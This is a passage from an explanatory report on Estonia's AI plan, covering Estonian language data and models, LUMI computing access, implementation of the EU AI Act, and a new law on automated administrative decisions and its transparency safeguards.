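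The text targets are harder to follow. The ministry also planned a ready-made package of 15 billion words of quality Estonian for training and testing language models. It was due by the end of 2025, a year before the matching indicator's deadline, and its budget was still "to be specified". The package is more than twice the size of the quality corpus, and the ministry does not explain how their quality standards differ.

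The law is another obstacle, because publishers and authors own much of the best text. The institute was to finish a legal analysis and a guide to collecting and reusing language data by the end of 2024. The subject was still on the agenda the following autumn. Eesti Teaduste Akadeemia's *Tehisaru ja aju komisjon koosoleku protokoll nr 3* (2025), the minutes of the academy's commission on AI and the brain, lists the legal aspects of using language data and the role of such data in training models as agenda items.

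The most ambitious action is to develop a large language model specific to Estonian language and culture, which the ministry considered critical for the language's future. It has no fixed deadline, and its funding was uncertain from the start. In their 2026 assessment, Russo and colleagues found no large language model credited to Estonian developers. More than 1,300 models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, had been trained on some Estonian. Only 99 were specifically for Estonian, and these were adapted from models first trained on other languages.

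Adapting an existing model is probably the sensible course. Leading models train on trillions of words, so even 15 billion words of Estonian would be far too few to build a competitive general model. The same text could do a lot to improve a model that already has general abilities. Estonia has also made a large amount of text available to Meta for training its models, and the plan provides for sharing data with European projects that build open models. The drawback is that Estonia would depend on foreign developers, who can change a model's licence or stop supporting it.

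Russo and colleagues doubt that a small country needs its own AI models, especially one where many people speak English, but they recommend more capacity to adapt models. ITL also expects Estonia to succeed by applying AI rather than building base models, yet it calls the full representation of Estonian in AI a matter of digital sovereignty and equality. These positions are compatible if good data and independent testing come first. The plan includes €292,000 for testing how well models and datasets handle Estonian language and culture.

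### One per cent of a supercomputer

Adapting a model takes powerful hardware, and since 2022 Estonia has had a share in LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland. EuroHPC owns half and a consortium of 11 European countries owns the rest. Members receive computing time in proportion to what they paid, and Estonia's share is 1% of the whole machine.

The most important part for AI is 1.7 million GPU-hours a year. A GPU is a processor that does many calculations at once, and a GPU-hour is one GPU running for an hour. Estonia could therefore keep about 194 GPUs running all year. It also gets 28.9 million hours on ordinary processors, enough to keep about 3,300 running continuously. This is plenty for university research and for adapting existing models, but leading AI companies train new models on tens of thousands of GPUs or more.

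By the end of 2023, Estonian users had used only about 40% of the national allocation. There was so little competition that everyone interested had been able to use the machine. The Economic Ministry said high-performance computing was hard to adopt partly because of its complexity, a shortage of experts and, on LUMI, data protection limits. Those limits are a serious obstacle for public bodies and hospitals, whose most useful data are often personal. The ministry expected Estonia to use its full share in 2024–2027. Its four indicators for computing cover users, the amount of computing, training for small companies and completed projects, but none has a target value.

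Researchers can also use smaller machines in Estonia. ETAIS, a consortium that runs scientific computing for Estonian research institutions and manages access to LUMI, has €600,000 a year for basic services. Russo and colleagues write that Estonia has no high-performance computing of its own. That seems too strong given the clusters the ministry describes, though none of them replaces LUMI.

The plan also called for a report, by the third quarter of 2024, on the country's computing capacity and future needs. The Justice and Digital Ministry's 2025 report, which the OECD assessment describes, appears to be that document. In it, the ministry proposed better conditions for data-centre investment and an "AI gigafactory" for secure processing in Estonia. ITL wants faster decisions and a clear strategy for both, based on realistic demand and competitive energy policy.

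Estonia's access to LUMI is secure only until 2027. The intended replacement, a project the plan calls LUMI2, is due to begin that year, and the ministry expected that taking part would maintain Estonia's access. The ministry also warned that the state must plan now to pay for more computing capacity after 2027, beyond the period the plan's budget covers.

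## How does the plan prepare Estonia for the EU AI Act and for automated decisions?

The plan's legal chapter addresses two problems. The EU AI Act applies directly in Estonia, but the state has to appoint the bodies that enforce it. Estonian law also lacked a general rule on decisions that a computer makes without an official, and the AI Act does not provide one.

The Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and regulates AI systems according to their risk. It bans a few uses, such as software that reads employees' emotions at work. High-risk systems include AI in medical devices and lifts, and systems that decide whether a person qualifies for public benefits. These are legal, but their makers must meet detailed requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and reliability. Chatbots are limited-risk, and their users must know they are dealing with a machine. Most other software, such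 as spam filters, has no new obligations.

The public bodies that the National Audit Office surveyed mostly rated their own AI as low-risk. That is plausible for tools that transcribe speech or count animals in trail-camera pictures. OTT, the Unemployment Insurance Fund's tool, is harder to classify because it makes predictions about individuals, and its risk level would depend largely on how much those predictions affect the help a person gets. The categories are also easy to misread. The auditors give emotion detection as an example of a banned use, but the ban covers only workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons.

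### What the Act leaves to Estonia

Each member state must name supervisors, set penalties within the Act's limits and offer at least one AI sandbox, a supervised service in which developers can test a system and check whether it complies with the law. States also decide whether supervisors may fine public bodies, which matters for Estonia because its AI plan is aimed largely at such bodies.

The Economic Ministry and the Ministry of Justice planned to make the necessary legal changes by the third quarter of 2025. This left little time to spare, since the Act required states to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. The ministries planned to open the sandbox in the first half of 2025, well before the Act's original deadline of August 2026. Experts there would examine a system's accuracy, quality and risks and recommend changes, and people could try the system under controlled conditions.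 The ministries had to choose a body to run the service and bring in outside expertise where necessary, for instance from the Data Protection Inspectorate.

The sandbox had a target of supporting 25 projects, up from a baseline of four. Those four went through an earlier sandbox for data and AI projects, so the number could rise even if the new service opened late.

At the end of May 2025, the Justice and Digital Ministry was still preparing the law. According to the National Audit Office, a draft was supposed to be ready for consultation by the end of June. That left three summer months for consultation and for the cabinet and parliament to consider the law. When the government set out its views on the AI Act in February 2026, it mentioned national supervisors and sandboxes in general terms but named no Estonian ones. Estonia may still have had them, since the subject was EU law, but the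 government's account leaves unclear whether the state met its 2025 deadlines, which authorities it has chosen and whether the new sandbox is working.

A delay would not be unusual. In early 2026 only nine of the 27 member states had officially designated their authorities, and ten more were in the process, according to *Building a centralised national AI authority* (2026) by the think tank interface. Poland chose to create a new commission as its only market supervisor. The Lithuanian Government has drafted a separate law, *Lietuvos Respublikos įstatymas dėl Europos Sąjungos dirbtinio intelekto akto įgyvendinimo* (2026), which covers the powers of the institutions involved, the handling of complaints and investigations into possible breaches.

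Estonia's plan suggested a different approach from the Polish model. It set aside €60,000 for a framework under which existing authorities would cooperate and share expertise when checking algorithms against various EU laws. This makes sense because existing authorities know their own fields, but it spreads a small number of AI specialists across several offices. The plan already lists a shortage of staff in the responsible ministries as a weakness.

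### A later start for high-risk systems

The Act's bans took effect in February 2025, and the rules for general-purpose models, the large models behind tools such as ChatGPT, followed that August. Most other provisions, including the high-risk requirements, were due in August 2026 or August 2027, according to a European Commission proposal. But companies were still waiting for the technical standards on how to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a simplification package that would postpone the high-risk requirements and amend several other digital laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

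The Estonian cabinet approved its position on 12 February 2026. Riigikantselei's *Eesti seisukohad EL digivaldkonna lihtsustamise koondpaketi kohta (Omnibus VII)* (2026) shows that the cabinet regarded the postponement as the most urgent part of the package. The Commission had proposed flexible dates, but Estonia wanted fixed ones so that companies and public bodies could plan. It also wanted enough time to adjust to the standards after they appeared, and it wanted the Act's relief for small and medium-sized companies extended to somewhat larger ones.

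Estonia was more cautious about giving the EU new powers. It accepted that the EU's AI Office should supervise general-purpose models and AI on very large platforms, but only for cross-border and systemic risks that a single state could not handle. It would welcome an EU sandbox that added something to the national ones, for example by testing systems meant for several countries. Estonia would let developers use personal data to find and correct bias in AI, provided they protected privacy and could justify any use of sensitive data. It did not want this permission to become a separate legal basis for processing data.

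Estonia largely got the timing it wanted. Under the agreed text, the high-risk requirements start on 2 December 2027 for systems in fields such as recruitment and public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, after which the Council could approve the same wording, according to the Council of the EU (2026).

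Both dates fall well after the plan ends, so it cannot show how Estonian organisations cope with the Act's most demanding rules. The delay helps developers more than the state, which still has to enforce the bans that already apply.

### Decisions without an official

Automated decisions do not always involve AI. A program that calculates a tax bill from a register only follows fixed rules, but the person who receives the bill still needs to know who is responsible for it and how to object. Some Estonian laws allowed public bodies to automate certain decisions, but no general law set out how to do so. The plan gave the Ministry of Justice until the end of 2024 to bring the cabinet an amendment to the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how public bodies deal with people. An earlier bill had lapsed with the previous parliament.

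The vehicle tax illustrates what the amendment had to settle. In June 2026, Illimar Pärnamägi of the Justice and Digital Ministry explained to parliament's constitutional committee how the system issues a tax decision, according to the committee's minutes (Riigikogu põhiseaduskomisjon, 2026). The database holds the content of the decision, the taxpayer's name, the date and the payment deadlines, and that data is enough to make the decision valid. The system creates a document only when someone downloads the decision. Nobody signs the document, but the system adds an e-seal, an electronic stamp that confirms which body the document came from.

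The date of such a decision is therefore not obvious. The seal records when the system produced the document, which may be later than the decision. Ando Kiviberg, who chairs the committee, pointed out that this could cause confusion if someone used the document after the law had changed. Pärnamägi replied that every decision must include its date anyway and that falsifying the date is a crime. The Supreme Court's administrative law chamber still wanted the new rules to require a seal. The committee agreed by six votes to one, with an exception for decisions that public bodies may communicate informally. It had no detailed estimate of the effect on the state's information systems, some of which might need considerable work.

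Members also disagreed about which decisions a computer should make. The vehicle tax is calculated from data in a register, so two officials should arrive at the same sum. For other decisions, the law gives officials discretion to weigh the circumstances and choose between outcomes. Under the committee's wording, a public body may automate a discretionary decision only if a specific law allows it and sets out the procedure.

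The original bill had applied the same limit to decisions that depend on vague legal terms. The ministry later considered this too restrictive because it could prevent automation even where it was feasible. The Isamaa party wanted to rule out automation in both situations and lost by six votes to one. Its concern about vague terms was reasonable. Deciding whether someone had a "valid reason" for missing a deadline takes judgement, even if the law dictates what happens next, and the committee's wording does not require a person to make that judgement. The main protection is the right to deal with an official in person and to be heard, which public bodies must tell people about.

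Parliament passed the amendment on 17 June 2026 by 46 votes to 7, with two abstentions. According to the Riigikogu, people should be told under the new rules why a system made a decision about them and how they can challenge it. The vote came about a year and a half after the plan's deadline for sending the bill to the cabinet. The auditors had expected the bill to reach the cabinet in 2025, but the ministry was still collecting comments at the end of that year.

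The consultation fell during the University of Tartu's exam period, and the law faculty sent its comments late, on 6 February 2026. In Tartu Ülikool's *Arvamus eelnõule "Haldusmenetluse seaduse ja avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise seadus"* (2026), the faculty argued that the bill would significantly affect fundamental rights and that the ministry's explanatory memorandum had not examined these effects sufficiently.

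A rule about decisions also does little to help people whose applications never reach the decision stage. Ivo Pilving, who chairs the Supreme Court's administrative law chamber, describes a case in which a police portal refused an application because it lacked a psychiatrist's certificate, which the applicant could not get in time because of long waiting lists. The Supreme Court excused the late application, since the Administrative Procedure Act requires authorities to accept incomplete applications and give people time to complete them. But the majority did not find the portal's design unlawful. According to a dissenting opinion, portals should accept incomplete applications and help people correct them.

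### Ways to check what the state is doing

The plan's other safeguards are meant to show people how the state uses algorithms and personal data, and to help public bodies find problems before they cause harm.

| Safeguard | Baseline | Target | Deadline for the action | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm transparency standard | 0 algorithms | 60 algorithms | Q2 2024 | None listed |
| Impact-assessment model and guidance | None listed | Finished model, guidance and training | Q4 2024 | None listed |
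| Privacy-enhancing technologies | None listed | More tools available | Ongoing | €2.6 million |
| Data tracker | 14 systems | 30 systems | Q4 2024 | About €2.8 million |
| Consent service | 21 systems | 30 systems | Q4 2024 | None listed |

The transparency standard is a common format for public bodies to explain what an algorithm is for and how it works. The Economic Ministry wanted it to cover most public-sector systems that help officials make decisions, and planned a legal analysis of whether to make it compulsory. If publication is voluntary, agencies can start with their least controversial systems and still reach the target of 60.

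Bürokratt's official description, whose title means "overview of the use of an algorithm", contains the kind of information the standard calls for. This one description does not show whether a full register is running or how close the state is to 60.

Under the impact-assessment model, an agency would examine an algorithm's possible effects on people and decide how to reduce the risks before using it. The ministry hoped to learn from Canada about impact assessment and from the United Kingdom about transparency.

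Public bodies could do more to look for problems early. In the National Audit Office's survey, 29 of the 48 respondents had assessed the risks of developing or using AI, and 22 had a separate risk analysis. Among the 20 that had built AI solutions, the most common ways of checking quality were user feedback (18) and having a person check the results (17). Only six had independent testing, and four had regular audits. User feedback can quickly reveal a bad transcription but is much less likely to reveal that a model treats one group of people unfairly. The auditors knew of no major security incidents involving AI in Estonia.

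Privacy-enhancing technologies let organisations work with data while revealing less about the people in it, for example by removing names and other identifying details. The data tracker lets people see who has viewed the state's data about them, and the consent service lets them allow the state to share their data with others, such as a bank. The ministry wanted to extend the consent service beyond finance. It also planned to make the tracker compulsory and to have it in all important information systems by the end of 2027.

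The targets for both services depended on changes to the law that had not yet happened. Ministries were to prepare roadmaps for the tracker by 31 October 2024, but only if the legal basis existed by then. The Public Information Act, which governs state databases, would be a natural place for that legal basis, but the National Audit Office reported that amendments to the act were not on the agenda in May 2025. A later draft amendment, *Avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise ja sellega seonduvalt teiste seaduste muutmise seadus* (2026), dated 14 July, defines the smallest unit of data in a database. It also stops public bodies from releasing data for general use if doing so could expose restricted information.

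### Too little law or too much

The Economic Ministry lists rules with gaps, unclear wording or weak enforcement among the threats, because they make misuse and errors more likely. It also lists overly strict rules, which could slow the adoption of AI, burden small companies and drive developers out of Europe. The plan gives little indication of which concern should take priority when the two conflict. For instance, a compulsory transparency standard would make the state easier to scrutinise but give every agency more paperwork.

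Clearer rules would ease both fears, and the National Audit Office's findings suggest that public bodies need clarity most. The auditors found that legal restrictions, mainly on personal data, had delayed or stopped AI projects. A public body may use such data only with a lawful basis. In health care, for example, staff may use a patient's data only once treatment has begun, such as with a doctor's appointment, so a hospital cannot simply train a model on its old records. But the auditors found that public bodies also did not know the data-protection rules well enough, which made them more likely to give up on a project.

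It is unclear how many projects have ended that way. Only two of the bodies surveyed said they had dropped a planned solution because of sensitive data, while more blamed a lack of money and expertise. The two groups' problems may overlap, since an agency without a lawyer who understands AI also lacks expertise.

The plan already included the guidance, training and advice that the auditors recommended, and it provided for a panel of public-sector experts who could discuss the lawful use of data with agencies. But the ministry observed that the Data Protection Inspectorate often acted more as a punisher than a helper, which gives unsure agencies a reason not to ask it for advice. A good sandbox could change that, because developers would get the regulator's view before they broke any rules.

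In March 2026 ITL called for AI regulation to be applied practically and proportionately. The government had taken a similar position in Brussels in February. It opposed special rules for AI in the GDPR, preferring rules that apply to any technology, and insisted that public bodies must be able to train AI when they need to. But it also wanted to limit automated decisions with serious effects to clearly defined cases, and to preserve people's right to speak to a person and contest the result.
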